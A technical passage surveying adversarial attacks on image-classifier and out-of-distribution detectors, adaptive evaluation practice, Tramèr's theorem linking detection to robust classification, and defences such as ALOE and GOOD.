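Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, the Mahalanobis distance caught 98% of ordinary PGD examples, while the MSP caught none. This agrees with the earlier results on attacks that ignore the detector.

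Borji's adaptive test used an attack that changes an image so much that people can no longer recognise it, while the classifier keeps its original label with nearly 100% confidence. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images at first. When Borji added even a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective, detection fell to 0%, and the classifier kept the original label on at least 99% of the images. A second detector, fitted to separate data, also caught none of them, so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector.

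This is strong evidence that the Mahalanobis distance is easy to lower, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary adversarial examples can lower it too. Borji's attacker made very large changes, with an L2 length of about 12, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. The attacker also had to preserve a label rather than change it. A developer who wants to rely on the distance against small changes would have to test it against such changes on their own classifier.

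Borji also found a detector that appeared to resist the attack. It used a separate covariance matrix for each class, and its threshold was set on the same images used to compute the matrices. The matrices fitted those images unusually well, so the threshold was far too strict and the detector rejected 77% of new clean images. With a threshold set on held-out images, its detection rate under the adaptive attack fell to 0%.

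### Combining detectors

Using several detectors should leave fewer gaps if each misses different attacks. The promising result calculated earlier for a second check assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but an attacker who knows both will look specifically for images that pass both.

*Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, tested three combined defences. One, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy against simple attacks, on a test set of half attacked and half ordinary images.

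He and colleagues first attacked each component separately. Reducing the colour levels on CIFAR-10 raised the average change an attacker needed from 0.214 to 0.945, which was still imperceptible. Smoothing gave no protection, with an average of 0.205. They then found images that the classifier labelled the same way with and without squeezing, so the combined detector did not flag them.

Another of the three defences combined detectors from separate papers. Evading all of them took hardly more change to the input than evading the strongest one alone. He et al. suggest this may be because adversarial examples made to evade one defence often evade others too.

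*TriScore*, whose detector combines three scores, gives a more recent test. Its attacker knows the detector and all its settings, and runs PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 4/255. The objective has a part for changing the label and a part for lowering the unfamiliarity score, with a weight that determines how much the second part counts. The table gives the joint success rate on 2,000 ImageNet images per network, with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images:

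| Network | Weight 0 (detector ignored) | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% |

At the best weight for each network, between 86% and 99% of the attacks succeeded. Swin-T appeared to be the best protected network when the attack ignored the detector, but it was the worst protected when the attack accounted for it, so results against unaware attackers don't indicate which network will be best protected against attackers who know the detector.

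Testing only a weight of 2 (last column) would have given the misleading result that most attacks fail. On three of the four networks, that attack did worse than one that ignored the detector, presumably because it placed too little emphasis on changing the label.

The paper states that its detector is not robust to this attacker. At least 99% of the same attacked images also passed each of five other detectors, including the MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score, although the attack was not designed for them. An attacker who guesses the wrong detector may therefore still evade detection.

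### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

By 2020, nearly every paper that proposed a defence included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to see whether these tests were good enough. They circumvented all thirteen using only known techniques. Many of the defences' designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what would break their own.

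One of the thirteen, from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, is a detector based on logits. It adds random noise to the input and checks how much the logits change. Its score reacts to two signs of attack:

- The label changes easily when noise is added, as happens with attacks that stop at the decision boundary.
- The classifier is unusually confident, as happens with PGD.

The detector's paper tested an attack that averages PGD over many samples of noise. This made the wrong label stable but left the classifier overconfident, so the detector still caught most of the images. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it caught only 17% of these. When the attack also took the noise into account, the detector caught none of the images and the classifier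 mislabelled all of them.

The detector relied on features specific to two familiar kinds of attack, not on a property that all adversarial examples share. The same may be true of any score that does well in tests that use only PGD or DeepFool.

Another of the thirteen was a network designed to make its gradients useless to an attacker. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many activations on or off. Its inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many slightly different copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The classifier would have been more robust with adversarial training alone.

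This is gradient masking, as with defensive distillation. For future work, *TriScore* mentions combining its scores in a randomised or non-differentiable way to deny attackers a clean gradient. There is reason to doubt this remedy, because it might stop the attack in the table without removing any of the images that attack found.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges part of this conclusion with a tool that searches through combinations of known attack techniques. In tests across 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 models, and did about as well or better on the others. Such a tool is a useful minimum test, but a failed search doesn't show that a detector is safe.

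Recent papers still include adaptive tests. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, ends its evaluation with attacks on the classifier and detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which makes a stronger claim, trains a detector on PGD attacks and then attacks it directly on three image datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector still catches a substantial share of successful attacks, and attackers evade it much less often than they evade the detectors it is compared with.

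Some of the paper's results call for caution. Detection was similar for the three L∞ attacks, one of which was the PGD attack used in training, but it varied between datasets for the Carlini-Wagner attack in L2. The detector also had a higher AUROC under attack without the "signature" that gives the method its name. The paper's tests are better than most, but many of the thirteen defences were also tested better than earlier ones. Its claim will be more convincing once other researchers have tried to break the detector. The next section explains a proof that links detection to robust classification, which can also be used to check very strong claims.

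### Does it help to raise the attacker's cost?

A detector that can be beaten can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder. Some attackers will give up, and others will have to make changes that people can see. But the added difficulty has to be measured, as the ten detectors of 2017 show.

Forcing attackers to change an image more is useful only if the increase makes a practical difference. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector made the necessary change five times as large, but people still couldn't see it. That increase would help only where something other than human sight limits how much an attacker can change the image.

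The comparison also needs a fair baseline. One of the ten defences gave the classifier a simplified version of each digit, which made a small, fully connected network almost three times as hard to attack. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to attack than the defended one.

For attackers who can't inspect the system, the difficulty of an attack depends on how much data they need, how often they must query the system and how well a substitute model works. A defence that fails against attackers with full knowledge could still work against these attackers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength. The results for the 2017 detectors are not encouraging. With the extra-class detector, attacks developed on a substitute model succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without a detector,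 and the average change to the input was only 4% larger.

The developer should measure the effort of designing an attack separately from the effort of running it. The first attacker to break an unusual detector may need weeks, but once the code is public, anyone can run it. He et al. needed at most three minutes of computing per image. The detector also burdens the defender with false alarms and slower classification. If it rejects 5% of ordinary inputs and adds only a few minutes to an attacker's work, it may hurt the defender more than the attacker.

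### Checking a claimed result

A claim that a detector withstands informed attackers is only as good as the attempts to break it. These are the main points to check:

1. *The results include attackers who know the detector.* They should give the joint success rate, and say exactly what the attacker knows and how much the image may change. An AUROC alone does not show how many attacks get through.
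2. *The false-alarm rate is fixed and measured on new clean images.* Otherwise a detector can look robust because it rejects nearly everything, like the one with a false-alarm rate of 77%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is stricter than the usual 5%.
3. *Attack success rises towards 100% as ε grows.* With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace the cat with a real truck photograph that the detector accepts. If success levels off well below 100%, the attack is failing for some other reason, and its results at small ε are not reliable either.
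4. *The authors tried several objectives and report the strongest.* For the dropout detector, a change of objective turned a 60% detection rate into a 98% success rate for the attacker. With *TriScore*, the weight between the two parts of the objective made a similar difference.
5. *They ran attacks long enough and repeated them.* Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack from different starting points can lower a defence's accuracy by 10% or more.
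6. *They also tried attacks that do not use gradients.* Some of these use only the classifier's scores, or even just its final decision. If they do better than gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably masked.
7. *They tested transfer from a substitute model, but not as the only attack.* Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness.
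8. *They count an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it.* Suppose one attack fools the system on images 1 to 6 out of 10 and another on images 5 to 10. Each has a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all ten.
9. *The code and trained model are available, and someone else has tried to break them.* Tramèr and colleagues could get the source code of all thirteen defences, which let them find weaknesses that the papers alone did not reveal.

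## Checking a claim against the link between detection and robust classification

A reader can also check a detector's robustness claim without running an attack, by working out what the claim implies about ordinary classifiers, which never reject an input. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every attack up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2, though the classifier would be far too slow to use. Researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are, so if the claim implies a much more robust one, the detector is probably weaker than its inventors believe.

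Tramèr illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% accuracy against any change of up to 4/255. The second is that a classifier and a detector together handle 90% of images correctly under any change of up to 8/255. Most experts would have doubted the first claim, because the best result at 4/255 was then about 79%. The second is harder to judge, but the two claims are equivalent apart from computing time.

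### Robust error when the system can reject

Treat the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at ε on a clean image x with the correct label y if it meets two conditions:

- **A:** It accepts x and labels it y.
- **B:** It labels every image within distance ε of x as y, or rejects it.

The *robust error with detection* is the share of ID images on which the system fails A or B, and the remaining share is its robust accuracy with detection. For a classifier that cannot reject, the robust error is the share of images x for which it mislabels at least one image within ε of x, including x itself.

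Without condition A, a system could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Condition A also makes a false alarm on a clean image count as an error, just like a wrong label.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the system has an error of α on clean images, counting false alarms, and a robust error with detection of β at ε. The theorem provides a classifier whose error is at most α on clean images and whose robust error is at most β at ε/2. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

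1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the system is robust at ε on a clean image x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂.

1. If the system accepts x̂, it labels it y. This follows from condition B, because x̂ is within ε of x.
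2. If the system rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something. The clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂, and by condition A the system accepts it.
3. The search may find a different accepted image, x′. This image is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. By condition B, the system labels x′ as y.
4. The classifier therefore returns y in every case. It can fail only on images where the system is not robust at ε, and these make up a share β.

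On clean images, the classifier copies every label that the system gives, so its error there is at most α.

Suppose images lay along a line, with a clean cat photograph at 0. The system labels images from −1 to 1 "cat", labels images from 9 onwards "truck", and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 8 on this photograph. If an attacker moves the photograph to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, and every image it finds that isn't rejected is labelled "cat". If the attacker moves it to 5, the classifier searches from 1 to 9 and could return either label. The guarantee covers changes of up to 4, which is half of ε.

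Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, only 000 and 111 are valid. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

### Where the assumptions enter

Step 2 of the proof requires the detector to accept the clean image x. If it rejects x, the search may find nothing or only an image with the wrong label. A detector that rejects 5% of clean images therefore reduces robust accuracy by up to 5 percentage points before any attack begins.

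Step 3 needs condition B to hold for every image within ε, since the search could return any of them. Catching only the images that PGD or another particular attack produces is not enough.

The step also relies on the triangle inequality, which makes two changes of ε/2 add up to at most ε. L∞ and L2 satisfy this inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which doesn't satisfy it, so the proof doesn't apply to patches.

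Finally, the classifier needs unlimited computing time. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine whole brightness levels, which gives about 10^2931 images to search. A gradient-based search would be much faster, but it might miss the accepted images.

A fast search can still be useful for testing. If it starts from an image within ε/2 of the original and finds an accepted image with the wrong label, that image is a successful attack within ε.

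### The converse

Tramèr also proves the reverse. One can turn a classifier with robust error β at ε/2 into a detector with robust error at most β at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on x, and the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ then has the same label as x̂. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so it has both the label y and the label of x̂. The label of x̂ is therefore y.

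This detector rejects many clean images because it accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to every nearby image. Its accuracy on clean images is the classifier's *robust* accuracy, which is usually much lower than the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

*Certified* defences, which compute a proof of robustness for each image, give some evidence that the factor of two also holds in practice. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang, Chen and colleagues was provably robust on 39% of images for perturbations of up to 4/255 and 33% for up to 8/255. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detector achieved almost the same accuracy at twice the perturbation size, and it was fast enough to run.

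### Running the check on CIFAR-10

Many papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can often compute a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − clean error − false-alarm rate − share of attacks missed

This calculation subtracts some images twice, such as those that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects, so the paper's actual claim may be stronger. An AUROC alone is not enough for the calculation.

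Suppose a paper reports a classifier that labels 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a detector that rejects 5% of clean images and catches 98% of attacks at 8/255. The bound is 100 − 5 − 5 − 2 = 88%, so the claim implies a classifier with at least 88% accuracy at 4/255. That is 9 points above the best result in 2021.

Classifiers have improved since then. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, listed its top CIFAR-10 model at 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the model on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it as first.

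The leaderboard has no figures for 4/255, but the top model's accuracy there must lie between its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy at 8/255. The older model behind the 79% figure allows a rough estimate. Similar models from the same team have an accuracy of about 88% on clean images and 64% at 8/255, so 79% is about 60% of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. If the same holds for the top model, its accuracy at 4/255 is about 86%. Attacking the model at that budget would give a firmer number.

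By this estimate, the invented claim of 88% is only slightly above the best classifier, so the check gives little reason to doubt it. The check is more powerful at larger budgets. If the paper reported the same error rates at 16/255, they would imply 88% accuracy at 8/255, more than 14 points above the top model.

Leaderboard figures can also be too high. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain that these figures are upper bounds, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images. The second-ranked model on RobustBench scored 75.28% against the standard AutoAttack but 73.10% against an attack adapted to the model.

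### The audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. These are the results for six detectors, including several from earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
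| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (L∞) | at least 76% | 30% |

The Mahalanobis result would still be a breakthrough. It implies at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the top model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% at the easier budget of 8/255.

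Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of performance against every attack. This is fair if a paper presents its detector as a general defence. If a paper claims only that its detector catches particular attacks, the implied classifier is not evidence for or against that claim.

Adaptive tests can also give implausible results. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9, and reported that it missed at most 5% of attacks while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. But that budget is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace the image with a real example of the wrong class. The attack in the test must therefore have been far too weak.

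Tramèr chose detectors partly because their papers reported figures that he could convert, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate of the proportion among detectors in general. Passing the check is also only weak evidence that a detector is robust, because the detector from *The Odds are Odd* passed even though Tramèr and colleagues had already bypassed it completely.

### Two recent claims

The claim in *Learning to Verify* easily passes this check. On CIFAR-10, its classifier mislabels 7.0% of clean images and its detector rejects 5.6%. Of the detector-aware attacks at 8/255 that fool the classifier, up to 57.5% also evade the detector. The bound on robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore 100 − 7.0 − 5.6 − 57.5, or about 30%, far below what existing classifiers achieve at that radius.

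The method is also already close to robust classification. Its detector is a second classifier trained to give attacked images their original labels. The system rejects an image when this second classifier assigns too low a probability to the main classifier's label.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, make a stronger claim for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. They chose a threshold meant to reject 5% of clean images, then attacked the classifier and detector together at 8/255. The system withstood the attack on only 21% to 23% of images with an ordinary classifier, but on at least 93.3% with an adversarially trained one.

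These figures cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If the adversarially trained classifier is 85% accurate on clean images, which is typical of such models on RobustBench, the system withstands the attack on 0.85 × 93.3%, or 79%, of all images. Subtracting 5 points for false alarms leaves 74%.

That is below the best classifiers at 4/255, so the claim passes the check. The result is still impressive because the network has under 2 million parameters, while the top model on RobustBench has over 300 million. Yun and colleagues say that stronger detector-aware attacks remain to be tried.

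A reader should run the check with the result of the strongest attack in the paper, because a weaker attack can make a system look much more robust. When Yun and colleagues used an attack that only queries the classifier's outputs, the system with the ordinary classifier withstood it on 97.6% of images, over four times the share under the joint attack.

### Why an impractical classifier would still be surprising

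One could object that a classifier with unlimited computing time might well be far more robust than a practical one. If so, a detection claim that implies such a classifier exists would not necessarily be suspicious.

Tramèr agrees that this is possible but considers it unlikely. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and there is evidence that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a simple artificial task, a robust classifier needs more training data than an ordinary one, however much computing it uses. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the difficulty is in extending that robustness to new images.

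Bartoldson and colleagues show that more computation helps somewhat. They raised the best accuracy at 8/255 from 71% to 74% by training larger models on more synthetic images. But they predict that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. They estimate that people would also reach only about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looks like its original class.

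These gains come from computation during training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses its extra computation only when it labels an image. Nobody has shown that extra computation at that stage could produce gains as large as those in the audit, such as the 22 points implied by the Mahalanobis detector.

### What the theorem leaves open

Robust detection remains possible, and the converse suggests that a reject option could be valuable. If the best classifier has a robust accuracy of about 86% at 4/255, then a detector with the same robust accuracy at 8/255 exists in principle, whereas the best classifier without a reject option reaches only 74% at 8/255. Building such a detector that runs fast enough is still an open problem.

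Results about computing time do not carry over from classifiers to detectors. Even if someone proved that no fast classifier could be robust on some task, a fast robust detector might still exist, because the theorem would turn it only into a slow classifier. Limits that hold for every classifier, however slow, do carry over. If no classifier can combine a certain clean accuracy with a certain robust accuracy at ε, no detector can combine them at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the proof supports 2ε.)

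The theorem also does not apply to attackers who ignore the detector. The Mahalanobis distance can detect PGD images on ImageNet almost perfectly without implying a robust classifier, because the detector may accept other images within the same perturbation budget that the classifier mislabels.

The theorem also does not limit the detection of natural OOD inputs. Its proof starts from a clean image with a correct label, and a photograph of a mushroom has no correct label among cats, dogs and trucks. A detector could reject every mushroom without making the classifier any more robust. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover mushroom photographs that an attacker has altered to pass as in-distribution, so detecting them needs a separate test.

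## Unfamiliar inputs altered to pass as familiar

An attacker can also start with a photograph of a mushroom and alter it until a detector built for cats, dogs and trucks accepts it. The altered image x′ has to meet two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and s(x′) ≥ τ

An attack on a photograph of a cat has to make the classifier choose a wrong label. If the photograph shows a mushroom and the classifier has no mushroom class, every label is wrong, so the attacker can aim for whichever class is easiest to reach or most useful.

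The attack is also easier to set up when it starts from an unfamiliar image, such as a mushroom given to a classifier with no mushroom class. If the detector uses softmax confidence, raising the probability of one class produces both the label the attacker wants and the high score needed to pass the detector. An attacker who starts with a cat, which the classifier was trained to recognise, also has to overcome the evidence for "cat". The mushroom's one disadvantage is that the detector usually rejects it before it is altered.

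The limit ε needs a different justification here. Sehwag and colleagues explain that the attacker wants to keep the content of the starting image, such as a logo that drivers should still see as a logo while a car's camera system classifies it as a traffic sign. An attacker with nothing to keep could submit a real photograph of a truck. In one test, Sehwag and colleagues dropped the limit and printed custom signs, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 95.2% of the time.

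They also attacked a commercial content-moderation service through its public interface. They altered 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise until the service labelled each one as explicit, gory or drug-related, which took about 3,000 queries per image. Someone could use such images to overload human moderators with pointless reviews.

### How many altered images get through

Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. They used PGD with 100 steps to raise the probability of a randomly chosen class. They also tested a classifier that its developers had trained to give low confidence to synthetic outliers. The table gives the share of altered images that each detector accepted:

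| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Low-confidence training, 8/255 | Low-confidence training, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

ODIN's good result on noise did not carry over to a Wide ResNet, where it accepted nearly all the altered noise images at some perturbation budgets.

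The attack only made the classifier confident, without accounting for ODIN's temperature or its change to the input, but this was enough to raise ODIN's score too. An attacker who follows the gradient of ODIN's own score should do at least as well, so these figures are a lower limit for detector-aware attacks.

The much better result for the low-confidence classifier is doubtful. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed 100% of the time, but when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit, the success rate was nowhere near that, so the attack must have missed images that would have fooled the classifier. They suspect that the classifier's gradients gave the attack too little information.

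### Why ordinary adversarial training does not close the gap

Adversarial training attacks each training image and teaches the network to give the altered version its original label. This controls the network's behaviour within ε of images from known classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks, but doesn't directly constrain it near images from unfamiliar classes, such as mushrooms. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) also argues that the resulting robustness covers only the known classes because the training includes no information about outliers.

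Sehwag and colleagues measured the gap on a Wide ResNet that had gone through adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They attacked it at the same budget and counted how often it gave a randomly chosen target label:

| Starting images | Target label reached |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 22.9% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% |
| VOC12 (everyday photographs) | 54.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% |

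This test had no detector, so it measures only control over the label. But the successful noise images had a mean confidence of 86%, so a softmax threshold would probably accept many of them.

The attack's success rate also depends on the target class. When the attack aimed for the class the network considered least likely, it succeeded on at most 12.2% of images from any of these sources. An attacker who only wants the detector to accept the image would aim for the most likely class, so the random-target figures probably understate the danger.

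Adversarial training also lowered this network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 87.2%, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network of the same design.

### Training on altered outliers

One remedy, *outlier exposure*, adds a large collection of unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. It works very well on unaltered OOD images but fails under attack. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ten-step attack with a budget of only 1/255 raised the FPR at 95% of such a detector on CIFAR-10 by 95.5 percentage points.

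Their own method, ALOE, alters both kinds of training image:

1. For each ID image, search within ε for the version with the highest loss on the correct label, and train the network to label that version correctly.
2. For each outlier, search within ε for the version whose probabilities are furthest from equal, and train the network to make them equal.
3. Add the two losses, multiplying the second by a weight λ.

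The loss in step 2 is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the network's output. It equals the average of −log p_c over the classes, where p_c is the probability the network gives class c. With ten classes, the loss is 2.30 when every class gets 10%. If an attack pushes one class to 91% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the loss rises to 4.15. Training on the altered input lowers the network's confidence at the point where the attack found it highest.

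Chen and colleagues tested ALOE against detector-aware attacks that alter OOD images so that the detector accepts them, or ID images so that it rejects them. They report AUROC improvements of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% on CIFAR-100 over the best earlier method, with almost no loss of classification accuracy. Leaving the outliers unaltered, or training only on altered ID images, gave worse results.

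A simpler variant adds one extra class for all unfamiliar inputs. Sehwag and colleagues combined this with adversarial training, using 5,000 ImageNet images as outliers. The success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4% at 8/255. Training on VOC12 photographs instead lowered it to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to outliers from another source. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1 point with one outlier dataset and 3.1 points with four. Each attack targeted a random CIFAR-10 class, and an attacker who accepted any CIFAR-10 class might succeed more often.

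The choice of outliers matters because most random images are easy to reject, so the network learns little from them. ATOM adds *outlier mining*, which selects informative outliers from a large pool. According to Lorenz and colleagues, its developers tested it against PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. *RODEO* (2025) trains on outliers adapted to the training data. Without adversarial training, its detection score on CIFAR-10 was 93.1 on clean images and 0.0 under a 1,000-step PGD attack. With adversarial training, the scores were 87.4 and 70.2. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training lowered the clean score slightly more, from 86.6 to 79.6.

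### A guaranteed limit on confidence

Training against PGD does not guarantee robustness to stronger attacks. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) compute an upper bound on the confidence that any perturbation within ε can produce. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each activation in the network.

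A small example network has two input pixels, two hidden units and three classes. An outlier has the pixel values (0.5, 0.3), and the attacker may change each by 0.1.

1. The first pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the second from 0.2 to 0.4.
2. The first hidden unit computes the sum of the pixels, so it lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The second computes the first pixel minus the second. Its lowest value is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and its highest is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.
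3. Call the hidden units h₁ and h₂, and let the logits be h₁ + h₂ for cat, h₁ for dog and 2h₂ for truck. Cat leads dog by h₂, which is at most 0.4. It leads truck by h₁ − h₂, which is at most 1.0 − 0 = 1.0.
4. The softmax depends only on these leads, so the probability of cat is at most 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4) + exp(−1.0)) = 49%.
5. The same calculation gives limits of 42% for dog and 33% for truck. No attack within the budget can therefore raise the MSP above 49%, and a detector with a threshold of 50% is certain to reject the image.

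The actual maximum is 44%, at the pixel values (0.6, 0.4). The calculated limit is higher because the calculation treats the hidden units as independent. It allows h₁ to be 1.0 while h₂ is 0, but no pair of pixel values in the range produces both. In a deep network this overestimate grows from layer to layer, and the limit is usually useless for a network trained in the ordinary way.

GOOD therefore trains the network to keep the limit low on outliers. It minimises log(a²/2 + 1), where a is the largest lead that any class could have over any other. In the example, a is 1.0. The loss uses a logarithm because a can be enormous at the start of training.

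Some training outliers look like ID images, so training for low confidence around them also lowers confidence on ID images. GOOD₈₀ therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest limits. For the rest, it penalises only the leads on the unaltered image.

The table gives results for networks trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, at ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The last three columns are AUROCs for unaltered OOD images, for the strongest attack found, and for the guaranteed limits:

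| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.5% | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| SVHN | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| SVHN | ACET | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| SVHN | GOOD₁₀₀ | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
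| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

ACET, an earlier method by Hein and colleagues, trains on outliers altered to raise the network's confidence, much like the second step of ALOE. All the attacks were detector-aware, because they maximised the confidence the detector uses as its score. They ran for 500 steps from five starting points.

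On SVHN, the guaranteed AUROC is nearly as high as the measured result. On CIFAR-10, it is worse than guessing, although well above what outlier exposure achieved under attack. Applying the worst-case loss to all outliers raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images to 70.0%. ACET did much better under attack than GOOD₈₀, but its worst-case AUROC could be anywhere between 0% and 74.5%.

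The attacked column may overstate robustness. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that far from the training data, every unit in a layer can be off, which makes the gradient exactly zero and leaves an attack with no direction to follow. They would have greatly overestimated the robustness of some methods if they had not also tried images from attacks on other models.

A guarantee also holds only around the images it was computed for. A deployed detector receives the altered image without the original, so the figures describe how often the guarantee holds on a test dataset, and it can fail on another. Trained on MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, GOOD₁₀₀ separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, but its guaranteed AUROC for letters was 3.3%.

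GOOD barely changes the classifier's accuracy in the table. But all the CIFAR-10 networks there share a plain design that is only 90.1% accurate with ordinary training, about 5 points below the Wide ResNet in Sehwag and colleagues' tests. If certification restricts a developer to such designs, that lower accuracy is one of its drawbacks.

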